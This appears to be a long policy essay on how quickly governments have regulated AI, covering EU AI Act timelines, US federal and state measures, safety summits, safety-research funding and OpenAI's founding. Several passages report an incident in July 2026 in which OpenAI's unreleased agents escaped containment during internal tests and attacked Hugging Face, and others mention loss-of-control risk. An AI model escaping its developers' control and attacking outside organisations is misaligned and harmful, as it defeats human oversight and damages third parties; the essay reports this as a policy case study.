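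This is a strong objection to rules that name a particular technique or a fixed level of computing power. It is much weaker against duties to report serious accidents or let inspectors in, because those duties can stay the same while the technology changes. Van Weel wanted governments to follow the technology closely and update their rules quickly rather than wait.

### When the harm cannot be undone

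Waiting for the first accidents is much riskier when nobody could recover from them. To see how much difference this makes, let p be the chance that a technology turns out to be dangerous and L the loss if it does. Let e be the share of that loss that an early rule would prevent and a later one would not. An early rule that costs c is worthwhile when

p × e × L > c.

Suppose a new car part has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the loss would be 200 and an early rule would cost 10. A recall after the first crashes would prevent most of the harm, so the early rule would prevent only an extra 20%. Its expected saving is 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4, which is less than its cost, so the government should wait. If the loss were 10,000, the same rule would save 200, far more than its cost. If the harm were extinction, a later rule would prevent nothing, so the early rule would probably prevent more than an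 extra 20% as well.

A government therefore needs less evidence before it acts against irreversible harm, but it still needs a rule that works. If the early rule were badly aimed and prevented only 0.05% of the loss, it would save 0.5 and cost 10. That cost can include irreversible harm too, such as the deaths of patients who were waiting for a treatment. *Reason* and van Weel give good reasons to expect a low e and a high c from rules that legislators write in ignorance, but they do not show that every early rule has this problem.

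Governments can avoid some of the delay by requiring approval before a product is sold. American companies already need approval to sell a new drug, so the public doesn't have to wait for a new law for each drug. Amodei's June proposal would apply the same idea to AI. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that was too dangerous.

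This approach also delays good products. Amodei complains that a drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. He can reasonably want more caution for AI than for medicine, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, while people might not be able to withdraw an AI system that had escaped their control. But a power to block a model's release, like Musk's peer review, would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

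## How fast governments have acted on AI

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union and California already had binding safety rules for companies that build such models, but the US Congress had passed none. The complaint that governments are ten years behind is therefore much more accurate for some governments than for others. It is also more accurate for ordinary harms, such as biased hiring software, than for catastrophic ones.

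### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to its *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence*. RTR, an Austrian regulator, dates the political deal on the text to December 2023. The later dates come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
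|---|---|---|
| **Parliament and member states agree on the text** | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| **Act enters into force** | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| **First bans apply** | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| **Duties for general-purpose models apply** | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| **Commission can enforce those duties** | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| **Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply** | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
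| **Duties for high-risk systems in products apply** | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The Act binds companies that offer AI in the EU, including foreign ones, but most of it concerns ordinary harms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties cover AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Catastrophic risk falls under the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission's voluntary code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the systemic risks. The two slowest steps in the table therefore have little to do with extinction.

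The EU's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators worked most of them out after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They reached a deal just over a year after that release. The duties applied two years and eight months after the release, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The slow procedure helped in this case, because if the EU had finished its law in early 2022, it would have had to reopen it to cover the systems that now worry people most.

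The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European standards bodies missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and several countries were late in setting up authorities. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was eight months after the proposal and six days before the duties were due to start. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, which could have delayed the duties again, but legislators chose fixed dates.

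The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. So the EU can propose a ban and start applying it in about a year when its governments agree.

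The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It first used its powers on 24 August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when it sent companies formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the safety questions went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* also quotes her as saying the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to evaluate.

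*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers began. That is few people to check about ten of the world's most advanced developers, so the start date may make Europe look readier than it is.

### The United States

American governments have produced many more measures, which often pull in opposite directions.

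| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | Biden signed it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risk and other harms |
| **Ten-year ban on state AI laws** | The Senate rejected it in July 2025 | Would have bound the states | Would have blocked most state AI rules |
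| **Executive Order 14365** | In force since December 2025 | Federal agencies | State laws that the administration thinks too strict |
| **Order on sharing models before release** | Trump signed it in June 2026 | No developer, because sharing is voluntary | Security risks from new models |
| **White House accord** | Six companies signed it in September 2026 | Nobody | Safety of advanced AI |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A bill in the House | Would bind developers that train the largest models | Catastrophic risk |
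| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | A bill in both houses | Would bind every person and company | Catastrophic risk |
| **California's frontier AI law** | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Catastrophic risk |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| **Colorado's AI Act** | The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 | Companies that make or use AI for decisions about people | Unfair decisions on jobs, loans and housing |
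| **Illinois's law on AI in employment** | In force since January 2026 | Employers | Discrimination |

Joe Biden acted quickly, signing his executive order on AI 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The order used a Korean War-era law to make developers report the results of safety tests on their largest models. But a president can easily revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

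In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on most state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

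None of these steps is a statute. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. The pressure may have worked anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Musk's company was suing over a state AI law nine years after he told governors to regulate AI. He could consistently do both, since the law dealt with unfair decisions and he had warned about danger to civilisation, but the lawsuit makes it harder for him to complain only that governments are slow.

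Industry has a reasonable argument for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, says states may define AI products differently and small firms will struggle most to follow fifty sets of rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answers that the states stepped in because Congress did nothing. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia said of that provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

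The states have been busier, enacting 131 AI laws in 2025 alone by one industry count, though few of these concern catastrophe. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later, which took effect within about three months. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Both laws make large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents. A company that follows its published plan can still build a dangerous model, because neither law requires it to get a licence first.

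### The accord and the proposed ban

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei called for pacing. The six were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A promise can come much sooner than a law because nobody has to agree on penalties, but this also means that a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it.

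Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act six days earlier. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

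*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, might cover less capable systems than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and some might say the best models of 2026 fit the definition. A workable ban needs a threshold below superintelligence itself, but this one is so low that the new department might have to supervise the destruction of systems that companies already sell.

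### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027, and any bill Congress has not passed by then lapses and needs a sponsor to reintroduce it.

Democrats have large majorities in both houses but still need Republican votes to pass most laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans must join even if every Democrat votes yes. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree about how to regulate AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes proposals that range from federal technical standards to charters like those for banks, and suggests that no comprehensive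 law may pass without a major AI incident.

The FRONTIER Act is probably the most important bill to watch. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

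In November Trahan began rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of the month. On 4 December AP reported that Congress still had no clear agreement on what a final law should include. Leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to voluntarily report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

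### China and the United Kingdom

China acted fastest after ChatGPT's release. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, eight and a half months after the release. The rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and exempt systems that are developed but not offered to the public. They mainly address forbidden political content, false information and personal data, so they do little about loss of control. China's record shows that a government can regulate AI within a year if it knows what it wants to control and faces little opposition.

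Britain's government decided in March 2023 not to write a general AI law and asked existing regulators to apply their own rules to AI. Those rules bind companies but were not written for catastrophic risk. The government elected in 2024 said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. Its experts can test new models only if developers agree.

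### How late the rules were

The next table shows how long the rules for frontier developers came after three events: Musk's speech about summoning the demon, the release of ChatGPT, and the first publicly documented case in which a lab's agents escaped and attacked other organisations.

| Rule | After Musk's speech (October 2014) | After ChatGPT (November 2022) | Before or after the attack on Hugging Face (July 2026) |
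|---|---|---|---|
| **EU duties** | 10 years 9 months | 2 years 8 months | 11 months before |
| **California's law** | 11 years 2 months | 3 years 1 month | 6 months before |
| **EU enforcement powers** | 11 years 9 months | 3 years 8 months | 3 weeks after |
| **New York's law** | 12 years 2 months | 4 years 1 month | 5 months after |
| **Federal safety law** | None after 12 years | None after 4 years | None after 4 months |

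Only the first column shows a delay of about ten years. In 2014 a government could have hired experts and paid for research, as Musk more or less suggested three years later, but it could hardly have written useful rules for systems that nobody knew how to build. Musk himself measured delay from when AI becomes dangerous. Even counting from ChatGPT's release, which is an early date for that, the delay in Europe and California was three to four years.

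Europe and California adopted AI rules before the attack. Governments rarely act this early, and the American guidelines on recombinant DNA are a closer precedent than the history of seat belts. Yet the rules did not prevent the attack. The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI in July, and California's law mostly requires companies to publish their precautions and report what goes wrong. Putting the rules into force earlier would not have helped much unless they had also required stronger containment during internal tests.

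The claim is stronger for ordinary harms. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's applications. The EU's duties for hiring software will apply in December 2027, nine years and two months later. Hiring discrimination was already illegal, with or without software, so applicants had some protection in the meantime. Critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms could cite this delay, although missing standards better explain its last 16 months.

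### How far AI moved in the meantime

AI can change a great deal in three or four years. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs but could not complete a long task on its own. By the time the Commission could enforce the Act, AI agents were finding software flaws and breaking into companies' computer systems.

METR has tried to measure this progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI can complete. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double nine times in the 63 months between the EU's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers, making the tasks about 500 times longer. The tasks would become 35 times longer during the three-year override of state laws that Fiefia opposed, and about a third longer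 in the three months between Newsom's signature and the start of California's law.

The calculation shows why a delay of a few years matters more for AI than it did for cars. Four years of delay could leave a regulator with tests for a kind of system that no leading company still builds. But the danger from AI does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, and a duty to report accidents can still be useful as models improve.

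### Slowness and refusal

Technology leaders often complain that governments are slow to make rules on AI when the governments they describe have decided against making them. Deadlines, expert staff and permanent legal powers can speed up a government that wants a rule and is taking years to produce it, but they do not persuade a government that opposes the rule.

The EU has mostly been slow to regulate AI. Britain refused to in 2023 and has been slow since, while California refused once and then acted within a year. Washington has mainly refused. The Republican-led Congress promoted AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits, as NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* notes. He thinks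 AI is vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. His view may be mistaken, but he acted on it quickly, cancelling his predecessor's safety order on his first day in office.

His administration can also move quickly on AI when it wants to. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that a former executive of a company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within 18 days, the Commerce Department had issued a binding rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad. Officials may already have been working on the rule, and it restrains foreign developers more than American ones. Still, the speed of the response suggests the federal government has the legal tools and staff to act on AI within weeks or months.

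Virkkunen is convinced that countries that refuse to regulate AI will return to the question very soon, because without limits they risk very serious incidents. The new Congress may prove her right, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. In the autumn of 2026, according to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, Trump could still be vetoing legislation more than a year after that time runs out, however fast Congress passes it.

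## What the warnings have led to

Hinton addressed his warning to Congress, which has yet to act on it. Earlier warnings had more effect outside legislatures. They brought money into safety research, helped to create at least two frontier labs and encouraged governments to hold summits. But these events may have had other causes, and the release of ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for much of what happened after 2022.

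### Money for safety research

The best-documented chain of events led to the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls sharing a taxi in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. The following year, the two men and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, proposed the centre to study "extinction-level" risks (CSER, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*).

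Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and CSER helped it organise its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Musk, a CSER adviser, attended and then gave $10 million for research, most of it technical, according to CSER (2015). *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed. The researchers' open letter probably affected the timing of his gift more than his opinion, since he had been warning about AI for months.

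Nearly 300 teams applied in the first round, and 37 received about $7 million in total. Musk's money covered up to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had helped found, added $1,186,000 after reviewing the applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff thought that the projects added with this money would almost certainly have been rejected without it. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the 37 would have found funding elsewhere, so Musk and Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for all the research they funded.

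The projects ranged from teaching machines human preferences to keeping people in control of autonomous weapons. AI Impacts, which began surveying researchers the next year, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the grant to pay for another year of work. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions.

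Moskovitz and Tuna have since become much larger donors than Musk in this field. They have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

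*AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main donors, though many of its figures are estimates. By those figures, Coefficient supplied roughly 70% of the total in 2025, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Safety research outside the companies therefore depends heavily on one funder's judgement. Even $1 billion a year is only about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

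Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in March 2015, soon after Musk and Gates had spoken out, so the early warnings may have influenced it. Its head of AI grantmaking attributes the recent growth in this area to other causes: rapid technical progress, AI companies' revenue, personal experience of using AI, and experts who now expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money.

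### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

Musk's 2015 gift to safety research was small compared with his plans for a laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails in which he and Altman planned it, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

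A month later Altman suggested that five people should govern the technology: himself, Musk, Gates, Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. He also advised delaying a letter asking governments for regulation until the lab was under way. Musk agreed to everything.

Musk gave a more personal account in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and recalling an event from 11 years earlier. The emails are better evidence that he feared Google. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

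They are weaker evidence about Altman, who was writing to Musk, a possible donor, and had reason to appeal to his fears. In September 2017 Altman's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

OpenAI competed with Google from the start. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave about $38 million, nearly four times his gift for safety research, and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch.

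By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more money than a charity could raise. They discussed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it and hold most of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI was meant to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that this structure could make Musk the dictator. Musk stopped the discussions and threatened to end his funding. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left its board soon afterwards.

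Anthropic, another frontier lab, grew out of a similar distrust. Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded the company in 2021 to put more weight on safety. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the main donors to safety research, invested in its first round of $124 million, which Tallinn led.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by turning it into a business. He sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suffering from "sour grapes".

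On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The jurors decided that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

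The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise. Musk said the next day that he would appeal. But the judge thought that substantial evidence supported the jury and had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that a nonprofit's charter would bind a frontier lab, because the court never ruled on that question.

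### Whether the warnings sped up the race

This history suggests that people who feared a race helped start one. Talk of immensely powerful machines drew ambitious people and investors into the field. Fear that the wrong company would build such machines first then gave those people a reason to found competitors, which bid for the same researchers and pushed one another to release products sooner.

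Altman has accepted part of this argument. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but the emails show that fear of AI was part of the case for founding the company.

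Musk heard a related objection three weeks after the launch. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails told him that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger, because sharing its research openly would not make AI safe. Sutskever answered that the company could share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI later became more secretive. That made it harder for reckless developers to copy its work, but it did not slow the race, since a secretive competitor still puts pressure on everyone else.

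The main reply is that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, seven months before Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Without OpenAI, the race to sell AI might have started later. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. It announced a competing product, Bard, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google might otherwise have waited longer, though some other company could have forced it to act. Because the warnings helped lead to OpenAI's founding, they probably brought the commercial race forward, though nobody can measure by how much.

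An earlier race is worse only if the lost time was worth more than the safety work that people funded because of the same fears. Amodei thinks researchers could have learned little from the weak models of 2023, which suggests that the lost years were not very valuable for alignment. They would have been more valuable to governments, which could have used them to hire experts and write laws.

### Summits and safety institutes

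Governments began to discuss extinction in public in 2023. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The Statement on AI Risk followed six days later, and in early June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. The timing makes it likely that the leaders influenced him, but his government had already started work in April, when it promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models.

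The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration imposed no duties on companies. More usefully, several labs agreed to let governments test new models, and the participating countries commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

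Musk attended and called for an independent referee to watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. On the second evening, he and Sunak held a public conversation at Lancaster House in London. Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job. Sunak mostly asked the questions, although his government would have had to write any rules. The conversation drew a lot of attention, but it can't have led to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced a week earlier.

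The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea later set up similar bodies. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Its tests of OpenAI's Astra are the sort of refereeing Musk wanted, except that it depends on the companies' consent. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

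At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic made this promise, and its decision in February 2026 to drop its own pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with it. No government can penalise a company for breaking the promise.

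Interest in the risk of extinction then faded at these meetings. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, Stuart Russell was still asking governments to do their duty. The summits left some governments with staff to examine AI but produced no binding limit on it.

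### What the public thinks

Public worry rose at about the same time as the warnings of 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In December 2022, 38% of 11,004 respondents said they were "more concerned than excited". In August 2023, 52% of 11,201 respondents said so.

The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk came out during those eight months, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT then, so the poll can't separate the effects of the warnings from those of using the product. The share was still 50% in June 2025, when Pew asked 5,023 people. Two more years of warnings had not raised it, perhaps because the people most open to them had already been persuaded. The question is also about daily life, so the answers don't distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of extinction.

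Support for regulation is broader. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, about three-quarters wanted strong rules on AI development, with oversight more like that of medicines than self-regulation by the industry. The institute campaigns for such rules, but the NBC exit poll also suggests that the public is pessimistic, since two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. That figure doesn't show that concern has risen from the 50% in Pew's survey, because NBC asked a different question and interviewed only people who had voted.

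Experiments are better at separating causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings can change minds at least briefly, but they compared messages, not speakers. To find out whether a technology leader's name adds anything, researchers would have to show people the same warning attributed to Amodei, to an independent scientist and to no one. Amodei's name might make the warning less persuasive, since many readers know that he sells AI.
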